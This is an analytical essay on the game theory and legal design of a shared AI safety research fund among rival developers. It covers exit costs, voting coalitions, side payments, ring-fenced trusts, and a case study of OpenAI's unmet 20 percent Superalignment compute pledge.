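An exit cost keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to join. Even with an exit cost of 1.424, the process reaches full membership only if country 4 joins first, which happens 19 percent of the time. Otherwise, two of the harmed countries form a pair and nobody joins them. C could likewise avoid an exit cost by never joining the fund. A, B and C would therefore also need a rule that no payment is due until all three have signed. Under that rule, C would get nothing if it refused to sign, and an exit cost above 4 would keep it in after it signed.

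Dividing the gains differently can lower the exit cost needed to keep members in. Grabisch and colleagues also propose a way to share the treaty's total payoff that gives country 4, on average, the 4.5 it would get outside. With these shares, country 4 would gain nothing by leaving and each of the others would gain about 0.4, so an exit cost of about 0.4 would be enough to keep every country in the treaty. They do not make this comparison, but it follows from their published payoffs. Redividing the gains would not help A, B and C in the original example, because all three have the same incentive to leave and none can compensate another without increasing its own incentive.

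### Exit costs that do not withhold findings

C's gain of 4 recurs every year, so a single penalty of 4 offsets only one year of free-riding. If the fund runs for five years, C gains 20 by leaving at the start, 16 after one year and 4 when one year is left. The table compares four possible exit costs.

| Exit cost | Effect on C | Does it withhold safety findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Delays the yearly gain of 4 | No |
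| Forfeited deposit | Removes the gain if the deposit is large enough | No |
| Lost access to results | Reduces what C nets outside from 12 to 0 | Yes |
| Damage to reputation | Hard to predict | No |

If members had to give one year's notice, C would keep paying 10 and netting 8 for that year, then could leave and net 12 as before. This would deter C only if it needed the money immediately, for example to finish a model before a rival. The notice period would also give A and B time to find another member or wind down projects. They might need that time, since companies have left research consortia before, including the American chip-making group SEMATECH.

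A deposit can remove the entire gain from leaving. Each developer could deposit 20 at the start of the five years and get back 4 for every year it stayed. The remaining deposit would then always equal what the developer could still gain by leaving. The amount needed depends on where the forfeited money goes. If the fund spends it on Q, C gets back $0.60 of every $1 it forfeits, so offsetting one year's gain of 4 would take a deposit of 10. If A and B keep the money, they have a reason to drive C out. A large deposit could also make it hard for a member to leave after the others had outvoted it.

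Cutting off access to the results is the strongest penalty and the least suitable for safety research, because an accident at C could hurt A and B too. A and B would have good reason to share an important finding with C even after C left, so the threat is also hard to believe. Delaying C's access by six months would have the same problems to a lesser degree. The fund could instead take away things that do not make C's models safer, such as its vote on future research or the right to advertise its membership.

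Leaving harms a company's reputation only if people notice, and they may not if the company just stops giving, as it can with the AI Safety Fund. Published annual pledges would make a missed payment visible. But Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and the risk of criticism did not stop either country. Concern for reputation might be enough to keep a developer in when the gain from leaving is only $4 million a year. If each developer paid $1 billion, the gain would be $400 million, and the damage to its reputation would probably not grow in proportion.

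### Paying in computing power

Contributing computing power instead of money could make developers more willing to stay, if it costs them less than it is worth to the researchers. Suppose A provides computing power worth 10 to the fund but gives up only 6, perhaps because the chips would otherwise be idle. If A left, it would save 6 and lose 6 in research benefits, so it would gain nothing. The largest developers may rarely be able to provide computing power this cheaply, since Anthropic has stated that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply.

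If a developer has no idle chips, it must take the computing power it contributes from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these sources in a model of a single lab. The lab begins with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. It goes through 18 months of rapid progress with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator tries to reduce that chance while limiting the loss of service to customers and the delay to new capabilities.

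A lab can take computing power from customers without changing the pace of progress. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In the main calculation, this reduces danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, for the same addition to safety research. But customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the lab will free from capability research when the period ends.

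Which source is cheaper therefore depends on how much of the lab's computing power customers can use afterwards. In Gan's main calculation, taking computing power from customers costs less than taking it from capability research only if customers can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total afterwards. In the two main cases, customers receive 95 percent if they can use everything that capability research releases, and 45 percent if they can use none of it.

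The threshold rises as the regulator asks customers to give up more computing power, because each further cut takes computing power that they value more highly. It also depends on how the lab initially divides its computing power. If at least 64 percent goes to capability research, that research is the cheaper source even when customers could use all the computing power released. Gan notes that, by Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers. If most of that was capability research, the answer for Anthropic would differ from that in the main calculation.

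When customers supply all the extra computing power and safety research receives most of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on assumed risks and on how productive safety research is.

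Gan's lab has no partners, so it cannot free-ride, and a 12-month limit on delay represents its rivals. In a shared fund, a developer would also consider what its rivals gave up. If C took its share of computing power from capability research while A and B took theirs from customers, C would fall behind. Each member would therefore prefer to take computing power from customers, even where taking it from capability research would otherwise be the smaller loss. The fund could require all three to take it from capability research, but they would then be agreeing to slow down as well as to share costs.

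The timing of contributions also affects whether members leave. In Gan's main case, the ratio of safety to customer computing power should fall by at least 10 percent a month while the regulator is free to adjust both. This is because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers get more from each unit of computing power as models improve. A member that contributed heavily at the start saves less by leaving later, but it also committed more before knowing how the others would use its contribution.

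### A fee on cooperation deals

Another possibility is to charge developers when they do business with each other. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges deals between AI developers to share computing power, data or technical discoveries. The intermediary takes a fee from each deal and spends it on alignment research. The fee is a *Pigouvian tax*, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. The harm here is that a deal speeds up development and leaves less time for safety research.

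The fee is calculated as

*fee* = *λ*e^(−*λτ*) × [2(*k* − 1) / *μ*] × *D*.

The first part is how much an additional year of safety research raises the chance of a safe release, where *λ* is the rate of safety learning and *τ* is the years of research before release. The part in square brackets is how many years earlier the deal makes the release, where *k* is the factor by which the deal raises the developers' combined value and *μ* is the annual growth rate of that value. *D* is the damage from an unsafe release.

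Developers will accept the fee only if it is less than their joint gain from the deal and less than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko expects both conditions to hold by a substantial margin for large developers but gives no figures. Suppose two developers, each worth $100 billion, make a deal that raises their combined value by 10 percent, or $20 billion. With *λ* at 0.1, *τ* at 5 and *μ* at 0.2, the deal brings release forward by a year, and the fee is about 6 percent of the damage from an unsafe release. The developers would reject the deal if that damage exceeded about $330 billion, because the fee would then be more than their gain.

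A catastrophe that destroyed both companies and harmed many other people could easily cost more than the deal is worth. If the fee covered that harm, the companies would reject the deal. This would be the right result, since the deal would do more harm than good, but the research fund would receive nothing. A lower fee would raise money without covering the harm. When the potential damage is very large, one fee cannot both discourage dangerous deals and pay for research.

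Developers could also meet through the intermediary and then make later deals without it. Kapelko would exclude any developer that did this from future deals, which would deter them if deals were frequent and everyone could see a violation. But three developers form only three pairs, so they would soon have little need for introductions. The calculation also assumes that an excluded developer loses all future deals, even though its former partners might still want to work with it directly. A promise not to work with it would have the same weakness as A and B's threat to dissolve the fund.

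The proposal also requires the research to do little to advance capabilities. Kapelko shows that if the share of work that advances them exceeds a threshold, adding deals cannot raise safety fast enough. In a stricter version of the model, even a small share makes a very large programme counterproductive. The intermediary would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate only weakly with general measures of capability. Kapelko acknowledges that researchers have no accepted way to judge this for interpretability, one of the fields a shared fund would be most likely to support.

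The fee does not end free-riding, because a developer that makes no deals pays nothing and can still use the research. The proposal does suggest a way to discourage members from leaving while keeping safety findings open to everyone. C would stay if it could make deals with A and B only as a member of their fund, and if those deals were worth more than 4 a year to it. But if the deals also accelerated C's capability research, keeping C in the fund this way would speed up the race between developers.

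## How a fixed coalition blocks reallocation

So far, the fund of A, B and C could spend money on only one research line, Q. Suppose it can also fund P, which might be a method for testing a kind of model that A and B sell and C does not. Spending 30 on P returns 20 to A, 20 to B and 2 to C. Each developer still pays 10, and the fund currently spends everything on P.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
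| Benefit if 30 goes to P | 20 | 20 | 2 | 42 |
| Benefit if 30 goes to Q | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Net gain with P | 10 | 10 | −8 | 12 |
| Net gain with Q | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Change from moving to Q | −2 | −2 | +16 | +12 |

*Reallocation* means moving the fund's money from one research line to another. Moving it from P to Q would double the group's net gain, from 12 to 24. But A and B would each lose 2, and their two votes are enough to defeat the move under simple majority. C would gain 16, but each member has only one vote, regardless of how much it stands to gain or lose.

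P is still a reasonable investment for the developers as a group, since it returns $1.40 for every $1 they spend, but by funding it they give up better research. An outsider who saw the fund producing useful safety work might not notice this loss.

### A majority that votes together

A *fixed coalition* is an unchanging group of members that votes together on every decision. A and B have a reason to form one because both prefer P to Q. With two of the three votes, they can keep the money on P. They could also have moved it there if the fund had started with Q. That move would have raised each of their net gains from 8 to 10 and lowered C's from 8 to −8. The existing funds offer no direct evidence of whether AI developers would behave this way.

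A shared interest in P might not hold the coalition together if the fund had more options. Suppose another line, X, returns 24 to A, 2 to B and 16 to C, for net returns of 14, −8 and 6. A and C would prefer X to P and could outvote B. Once the money was on X, B and C would prefer Q and could outvote A. Once it was on Q, A and B would prefer P and could move it back. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. In a research fund, every move would interrupt projects that need years to produce results.

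A can avoid the cycle by looking one vote ahead. If it helped C move the money to X, B and C could then move it to Q, where A nets 8 instead of the 10 it gets from P. A may therefore do better to vote with B every time, even against a proposal that would benefit it at first. Fear of what the next majority would do can thus turn two members with similar interests into a fixed coalition.

Theories of legislatures often predict that coalitions will change. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled members who bargain over how to divide benefits. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if a majority rejects it, another randomly chosen member makes a proposal after a delay. With three equally placed and patient members, the proposer keeps two thirds of the money, gives a third to one member for their vote and gives the other member nothing. *Strategic Complexity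 Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) traces two principles to this work. A proposer should buy as few votes as possible, and from members who will accept little.

Laboratory evidence partly supports the model. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had people play versions of the game and found that proposers took more than their partners. When nobody could amend a proposal, players moved towards forming coalitions just large enough to win. When players could offer amendments, they divided the money more equally but took longer to agree.

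In these games, members can divide the money however they like, so partners are largely interchangeable. The benefits of a research line are harder to divide, because they depend on whose models the research suits. A cannot replace B with C and keep the money on P, since C gets almost nothing from P. The prediction that coalitions will shift therefore applies better to a fund that can support many small projects in different combinations than to one with only a few research lines.

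### Why the current allocation matters

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, nobody receives anything until the members agree. Under the same rule, the fund would spend nothing until a majority of A, B and C approved a budget, and C would have some bargaining power. Suppose that each developer is equally likely to make the next proposal, that A and B would propose P, and that C would propose Q. When C proposes Q, A would net 8 by accepting but can expect 9.33 by rejecting, because the next proposal has a two-in-three chance of being P. A would accept Q if each failed vote cut what it could expect from waiting by at least a seventh.

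If the current allocation, P, stays in force until the members vote to change it, A loses nothing when a vote fails. A nets 10 by rejecting Q, so it can reject Q every year. P gives A and B what they want without a new agreement, so C has to make any change worth more than P to at least one of them.

Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, analysed three legislators who divide a new dollar each period. If a proposal fails, last period's division applies again. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis describes, each period's proposer eventually takes the whole dollar, whatever the original division and however patient the legislators are. The expected wait until this happens is at most two and a half periods. The final version of the paper appeared as *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004).

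Suppose last year's division of 30 gave A 20, B 10 and C nothing. If A makes the next proposal, it can take all 30 with C's vote, because C would also get nothing if the proposal failed. B could do the same. If C makes the proposal, it can offer B 10 and keep 20. Once one member has taken everything, the other two have nothing to lose, so the next proposer can take everything too. Some members even vote for an immediate loss, because a more unequal division will let them win votes with smaller offers when they propose.

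Coalitions can change in Kalandrakis's model because each legislator has an equal chance of being the next proposer, so the one who gets nothing this year may get everything next year. C is in a worse position in the fund. It would accept little in return for its vote because it does poorly under P, but A and B already have a majority without it. As in the model, however, members judge every offer against the current allocation.

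Members may also make moderate demands, even when each division of the money is the starting point for the next. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) cites models by Bowen and Zahran and by Richter in which members hold back because some future allocations would lead to outcomes that waste part of the money. The paper itself rules out such wasteful punishments, on the grounds that members would renegotiate to escape them.

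Control over which proposals reach a vote can matter as much as the votes. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), one agenda setter makes every proposal, and each successful proposal becomes the new default. With at least three rounds of simple majority voting, there is an equilibrium in which the setter takes everything. Suppose three voters have 10 each and the setter has nothing. The setter can take the first voter's 10 with the votes of the other two, who lose nothing, then take the second voter's 10 with the votes of the first and third. The first two voters now have nothing left to lose, and their votes are enough to pass a proposal that takes the third voter's 10.

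In the fund, A could use the same power to escape the Condorcet cycle. If only A could make proposals, it would move the money from P to X with C's vote and then never propose Q. A would net 14 a year, although X gives the group no more than P did. A fund should therefore decide who may make proposals as carefully as it decides how many votes each member has.

### A minority that can stop any change

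A *blocking coalition* is a group with enough votes to stop a change, whether or not it could pass one. If a change needs *q* votes out of *n*, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. In a fund with ten developers, five can block a change that needs six votes, four can block one that needs seven, and three can block one that needs eight. If the vote must be unanimous, one developer can block the change.

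The table shows where the money goes if A, B and C have one vote each, P and Q are the only options, and nobody can leave or compensate anyone else.

| Decision rule | Fund starts on P | Fund starts on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Stays on P, because A and B defeat Q | Moves to P, because A and B outvote C |
| Unanimity | Stays on P, because A or B vetoes Q | Stays on Q, because C vetoes P |

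Unanimity protects C if the fund starts with Q. If it starts with P, unanimity leaves C worse off, because C must then persuade both A and B instead of only one of them. A supermajority rule is therefore safer when members expect the first allocation to remain a good one. That assumption is risky in a young field like AI safety, where a research line can become outdated within a few years.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree before a change can be made. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. A new veto player makes no difference if it wants much the same as the existing ones. Under unanimity, adding a fourth developer with A's interests would not make the fund harder to change, but one with quite different interests could block changes that A, B and C would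 all accept.

One developer can also become a veto player under simple majority if votes are unequal. Suppose votes are proportional to revenue, so that A has 50 percent, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. B and C together have only half the votes, so they can't pass anything without A. A and C could move the money from P to X, where A nets 14. B and C would then want to move it to Q, but A could block the move.

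*Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, by Nunnari, reports a similar result for a committee that repeatedly divides a sum of money. One member has a veto, and each division stays in force until the committee agrees on another. Whatever the original division, the veto player eventually gets nearly everything, because it can reject any change that would hurt it, while the others cannot always do so. This takes longer if members are patient or if the veto player has less control over proposals. A fund with few research lines leaves less room for such gradual gains, but even a single move to X would hurt B badly.

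Unequal votes are less dangerous if members can easily replace one another. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) analysed a game much like Baron and Ferejohn's, but with unequal votes, and found that members with few votes can usually replace members with many, which keeps each member's power in proportion to its votes. When A has half the votes, B and C together cannot replace it. The danger is greatest in a small fund with one large contributor, which is the kind leading AI developers are most likely to form.

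### What C can achieve by threatening to leave

C may still have some influence through the money it pays. Suppose first that the allocation stays locked after a departure, so the remaining members must keep funding the same line. If C leaves while the fund supports P, the budget falls to 20 and C receives 1.33 in benefits without paying anything. Its net benefit as a member was −8, so it gains 9.33 by leaving. If C leaves while the fund supports Q, it gains only 4.

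| Research line | C's net if it stays | C's net if it leaves | C's gain from leaving | Net for A and B if C leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −8 | 1.33 | 9.33 | 3.33 each |
| Q | 8 | 12 | 4 | 2 each |

An exit cost between 4 and 9.33 would make C stay if the money went to Q and leave if it went to P. With an exit cost of 6, for example, C would net 12 − 6 = 6 by leaving Q, compared with 8 for staying. It would net 1.33 − 6 = −4.67 by leaving P, compared with −8 for staying. The exit cost would prevent C from free-riding on Q while keeping its threat to leave P credible.

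A and B have good reason to take this threat seriously. If C left P, A and B would each see their net gain fall from 10 to 3.33, so they should prefer to move the money to Q and net 8 each. An exit cost above 9.33 would remove the threat. C would then be trapped, paying 10 a year for research worth 2 to it, and A and B would have no reason to move the money. A developer that foresaw this might refuse to join.

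More generally, if C pays *c* and gets back *r*(P) or *r*(Q) for each $1 spent on the two lines, the exit cost *E* has to satisfy

*c* × (1 − *r*(Q)) < *E* < *c* × (1 − *r*(P)).

The width of this range is C's payment multiplied by the difference between the two returns. If 30 spent on P returned 8 to C instead of 2, the upper limit would fall from 9.33 to 7.33. The members would have to set the exit cost before they knew what each line was worth to C, so they could easily set it outside a narrow range. These figures are for one year, and at the start of a five-year fund the range would run from 20 to about 46.7.

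Even within the range, a higher exit cost weakens C's position if the fund can split its money between P and Q, because A and B need to move only enough to keep C from leaving. If a share *x* goes to Q, C gains 9.33 − 5.33*x* by leaving. With an exit cost of 6, C would stay once 62.5 percent of the money went to Q. A and B would each net 8.75 and C would net 2, for a total of 19.5, compared with 24 if all the money went to Q. With an exit cost just above 4, A and B would have to move nearly all the money. The best exit cost is therefore close to the lower limit, with some allowance for error.

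The lower limit disappears if A and B are free to choose again after C leaves. If C left Q, A and B would each net 2 by continuing to support it and 3.33 by returning to P. They would return to P, and C would get 1.33 instead of the 8 it gets by staying, so it would have no reason to leave even without an exit cost. C can leave and keep benefiting from Q only if the allocation is locked after it departs.

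Real funds would probably fall between these two cases. A and B could redirect new grants immediately, but they could hardly take back money from teams halfway through a project. C could also still use whatever Q had already produced. The longer the fund's existing commitments to Q last, the more C could gain by leaving before they end.

### Why C might not be able to pay for the move

Moving to Q is worth 16 to C and costs A and B a total of 4. If C paid each of them 2.5 a year, A and B would net 10.5 and C would net 3, so all three would be better off than with P. In theory, such payments should solve the problem.

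Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, explain when it would. In their model, committee members promise one another payments that depend on the result of a vote. The proposed reform benefits the group as a whole but hurts some members. If the reform would fail without payments, its supporters promise its opponents just enough to cover their total loss, and it passes. For A, B and C, that total is 4.

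C could divide the 4 between A and B. In a simple majority vote, C could instead promise all of it to A. Promising A only slightly more than 2 would not be safe, because B would pay up to 2 to keep A's vote. If A and B have agreed always to vote together, C has to satisfy both.

Lazrak and Zhang assume that everyone knows what the reform is worth to everyone else, that members have to keep their promises, and that nobody withdraws a promise without the recipient's consent. Without the last condition, the model may have no stable outcome. Each of these assumptions could fail in a shared safety fund.

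Only A and B know how much they would lose by giving up P, and both have reason to exaggerate. If each claimed a loss of 9 instead of 2, C would have to pay 18 for a move worth 16 to it and would refuse. C could offer less, but because the value of safety research is so uncertain, it would have to guess whether A and B were exaggerating.

The vote also recurs, so if C paid A and B once, they could take the money and vote to return to P the following year unless C paid again. A C that could not leave would pay up to 16 a year to avoid P. With an exit cost of 6, it would pay at most 12.67, because above that it would rather leave and let the money return to P. An affordable exit therefore protects C from excessive demands as well as from P.

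C could avoid paying for a broken promise by paying annually, and only while the money remained on Q. But annual payments would give C a stronger reason to leave. If C paid A and B a total of 4 a year, it would net 4 as a member and 12 outside, assuming the payments ended when it left and the allocation stayed locked. Its gain from leaving Q would rise from 4 to 8. An exit cost would then have to be between 8 and 9.33 to keep C in Q without preventing it from leaving P.

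Changing the members' contributions would work better than separate payments. Suppose C paid 14 to the fund when it supported Q, and A and B paid 8 each. The budget would still be 30, A and B would net the same 10 as with P, and C would net 4. If C left, it would take 14 out of the budget instead of 10, so it would get 9.6 from the remaining research. It would therefore gain 5.6 by leaving, compared with 8 under separate payments. C would have to pay slightly more than 14 to give A and B a reason to agree.

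Paying a rival directly for its vote could also create legal risk, particularly if the payment appeared to cover some other agreement between the companies. A published formula for contributions might be easier to defend, though the developers would still need advice on competition law before negotiating one.

### Agreements that depend on today's baseline

The current allocation affects both whether members agree to a move and how they divide the gains from it. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models this with players who can sign agreements, add wider agreements on top of them, and cancel them. The main example is countries that link their carbon markets. Two countries might link first and then sign a wider agreement with a third. Everyone covered by a new agreement must approve it. Cancelling an agreement also cancels any wider agreement built on it.

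Players who sign an agreement share the gain it creates over the baseline, which is the situation without the agreement. Applying the same method to A, B and C gives very different results for the same research. The table assumes that they all agree to support Q and divide the gain equally.

| Baseline | Net for each before the agreement (A, B, C) | Net for each after it (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
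| No fund | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8 |
| All three support P | 10, 10, −8 | 14, 14, −4 |
| C has left and A and B support P | 3.33, 3.33, 1.33 | 8.67, 8.67, 6.67 |

If the developers measure the gain from the current allocation, C has to pay A and B 6 each and still loses 4 a year. C could end up with 6.67 instead by leaving the fund and then negotiating its return. But as long as C stays, A and B net 10 each and would refuse to use either of the other baselines. All three agree that Q is better for the group, yet they might spend years disputing which baseline to use.

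Heitzig gives an example of a similar delay among four firms that set their output together. The least efficient firm gets 4.31 if all four sign at once. If it waits to join until the other three have signed, it gets 4.97, because it can negotiate from a stronger position. The full agreement still forms, but one period later.

An agreement that covers every player lasts. If cancelling it requires unanimous consent, every player would have to expect to gain from cancelling, which is impossible because the total payoff is highest under the full agreement. If one player can cancel it, any full agreement that the players actually reach still lasts, because a player that wanted to break it up could have taken the same step beforehand and would have had no reason to sign.

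It is less certain that the players will reach a full agreement in the first place. Three players always do, except in some cases of exact indifference when one player can cancel an agreement alone. For four or more, Heitzig proves this only under extra conditions, such as every player preferring every possible full agreement to anything less. Otherwise, players may keep rejecting agreements because of the baseline. Heitzig attributes this obstacle to vetoes by whoever holds the advantage today, but in the paper's four-player example, most vetoes come from players who get little under the current baseline. In the fund, either side could delay agreement, since A and B benefit from the current baseline and C would not want to make it permanent.

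That four-player example, which originally seemed to show that full cooperation might never happen, works only under an earlier definition of a profitable move. In the example, two pairs of players take turns forming and dissolving agreements, and their total payoff averages 180 instead of the 256 they could get by all cooperating. The earlier definition compared a move with the current situation. Under the present definition, a move must be at least as good as what the player expects from further negotiation, and any player can also propose to stay put. The cycle then breaks down, because in a cycle with a fixed order each player's prospects must fall at some point, and the player would rather stay where it is than take that step.

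A note on the revision of Heitzig's paper withdraws the counterexample, though parts of the discussion still assume it holds. Cycles in which the next move is random remain possible in principle, and Heitzig has not yet rechecked several later arguments under the new definition. The paper is therefore better evidence that full agreements last than that players might fail to reach them.

Heitzig also assumes that players can pay one another unlimited amounts. In the fund, moving to Q requires C to transfer at least 4 to A and B, directly or through higher contributions. If the rules limited C's transfers to 3, A and B could not both do as well as they do with P, and the money would stay with P. Heitzig acknowledges that a limit on payments could leave players permanently short of full cooperation. A limit could also make smaller blocking groups harder to hold together, and the paper does not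 establish which effect would be stronger.

Two further differences limit what the model can predict about A, B and C. Heitzig assumes that players who sign an agreement act together to maximise their joint payoff. Under that assumption, A, B and C would automatically choose Q, so the model leaves out the majority vote that keeps their money on P. The model also does not cover what happens when one member withdraws, as C threatens to do, and the others continue without it.

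## Ring-fencing part of the money

A and B might agree to move some of the money to Q to keep C in the group, but they could vote to move it back after C had paid. A *ring-fenced fund*, which is money legally or contractually reserved for a stated purpose, would let them make C a promise that they could not undo by an ordinary majority vote.

To set up a ring-fenced fund, the members pay the money in ahead of time so that nobody can withhold it later. They fix its purpose in a deed or contract and hand control of it to someone other than the voting members, such as a trustee. They also agree on one rule for choosing projects within the purpose and another for changing the purpose. If a simple majority could amend the deed, A and B could change the purpose at one meeting and move the money at the next.

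In the example, each developer might pay 10 at the start of the year, with 6.25 going to a trustee for Q and 3.75 to the ordinary budget. The trustee would have 18.75 to spend on Q. A and B would still control the other 11.25 and would spend it on P.

### How much to reserve

Suppose the deed reserves a share *x* of each year's budget for Q, and A and B put the rest into P. If C leaves, A and B must divide the remaining 20 in the same proportions. C receives 2 in benefits when all 30 goes to P and 18 when all 30 goes to Q, so it receives 2 + 16*x* when a share *x* goes to Q.

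By leaving, C saves its payment of 10. It also shrinks the budget by a third, so it loses a third of its benefits, and it bears the exit cost *E*. C therefore stays when

(2 + 16*x*) / 3 + *E* ≥ 10.

Multiplying both sides by three and rearranging gives

*x* ≥ (28 − 3*E*) / 16.

With an exit cost of 6, the minimum is 10/16, the same 62.5 percent as before. C then nets 2 whether it stays or leaves. A and B each net 8.75, compared with 3.33 if the money stayed on P and C left, so they have good reason to agree.

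| Exit cost | Smallest share for Q that keeps C | Net for A and B | Net for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 8 each | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 81.25% | 8.38 each | 5 | 21.75 |
| 6 | 62.5% | 8.75 each | 2 | 19.5 |
| 6.67 | 50% | 9 each | 0 | 18 |
| 8 | 25% | 9.5 each | −4 | 15 |

At an exit cost of 8, C nets −4 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. A developer that expected this loss would not join, at least if the fund could not start without it. To attract C, the deed therefore has to reserve at least half the budget, whatever the exit cost.

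The deed must reserve a share of the money rather than a fixed sum. If 18.75 had to go to Q every year regardless of how many members paid, all the money C withdrew would come out of P. C would lose only 0.67 in benefits and gain 9.33 by leaving, the same as if the fund had reserved nothing.

The formula describes C's choice before its next payment. Once C has paid its 6.25 towards Q and cannot reclaim it, leaving would save C only the other 3.75 and lose it 0.25 in benefits from P. An exit cost of 3.5 is then enough to keep C in until the next payment is due. Paying several years ahead would extend this effect, but C would have to commit more money under the deed before seeing any results.

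The members could also agree to end the reservation if C leaves. A and B would then return to P and C would receive only 1.33, so the share needed to keep C falls to a third of the figure in the formula. Even with no exit cost, reserving 58.3 percent would be enough. But if C did leave, research that makes all three developers' models safer would end, possibly with projects half finished. Withholding findings from C has much the same drawback.

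### Gift, trust, escrow or separate non-profit

The table describes the usual position in English and American law. The details vary by jurisdiction and depend heavily on the agreement's wording.

| Legal form | Who controls the money | What C can take back on leaving | Who can usually sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted gift | An existing charity | Nothing, unless the gift agreement provides for a refund | A public official such as an attorney general; the donor if the agreement gives it that right |
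| Charitable trust | Trustees | Nothing, if the trust is irrevocable | A public official or another trustee; in many American states, also whoever created the trust |
| Escrow | A neutral agent, such as a bank | Whatever the contract allows, which may include all money not yet released | Any party to the contract, including C |
| Separate non-profit | The organisation's board | Nothing | A public official or a director; donors only rarely |

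Escrow gives C the clearest right to sue but is the weakest commitment. The parties can cancel the contract if they all agree, and if C can reclaim money that the agent has not yet released, paying in advance no longer discourages it from leaving. With a restricted gift, C cannot take the money back, but if the charity misuses the money, C may have to persuade a public official to act. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is a gift for a stated purpose, and OpenAI says the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer it.

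An irrevocable charitable trust probably suits A, B and C best, provided the deed gives every contributor the right to sue, including one that has left. Courts generally uphold a trust for a purpose, rather than for named people, only if the purpose is charitable and benefits the public. This requirement would help protect the reserve, because a testing method useful to only two companies would be unlikely to qualify. The deed should also name a successor to the trustee. Otherwise control could pass to the funders' association, as it did when the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund.

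A separate non-profit can employ its own researchers, but A and B might appoint most of its board. Sending company money through an intermediary foundation can also leave the recipient just as dependent on the company. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an institution that would look for signs of AI systems escaping human control, warns of this and recommends treating such money as cautiously as a direct payment.

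Computing power is harder to ring-fence than money. *Signals in the Noise* recommends explicit agreements to stop developers that lend computing power from influencing what the recipient studies or publishes. Even with such an agreement, the chips usually stay in the developer's data centres, so the developer can cut off access to them, which it cannot do with money already held by a trustee.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

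OpenAI once reserved computing power for safety research but gave no one outside the company a way to enforce the commitment. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Citing half a dozen anonymous sources, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. The team's computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between these reviews, but senior managers routinely refused.

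The promise was also too vague to measure. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the final year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking the promise. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips.

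Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. One said it had existed from the start. The sources said only Sutskever had enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for the team's share. A ring-fence is meant to protect a team's share without relying on that kind of influence.

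In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it would continue to devote 20 percent to "safety-related research" over multiple years. This is a much broader purpose than controlling superintelligent systems. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could reasonably count work outside the disbanded team. But it had also described the team's work as additional to its existing research on problems such as misuse and bias, so counting the existing research towards the 20 percent would have weakened the promise.

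According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. These accounts come from journalists and their sources, not from an audit, but they are consistent with one another, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The case shows that a public promise may achieve little when the managers who decide whether to keep it also want the chips for products. An enforceable promise would have needed a set number of chip-hours each quarter, an auditor who could check them, and an outsider with the right to sue. The case does not show how a coalition like A and B would behave, because no rival had paid towards the 20 percent.

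### Published proposals for reserving safety money

Researchers have proposed compulsory minimums for safety research and a pooled fund for testing models. Apparently, none has proposed a shared research fund that protects part of its budget from its members' votes. Some proposals set only a target. For example, Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

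AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government require each leading developer to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research and publish the results. A developer could instead donate the computing power to outside non-profits. The minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities instead, and might later rise to 25 percent. In that case, another 70 percent would have to serve outside customers, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

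Auditors with access to each company's internal records would check that the company published its results and code. With the auditors' agreement, the company could withhold some material, such as code that revealed the design of its models. AI Futures Project calls the proposals tentative and says it developed them in about a week.

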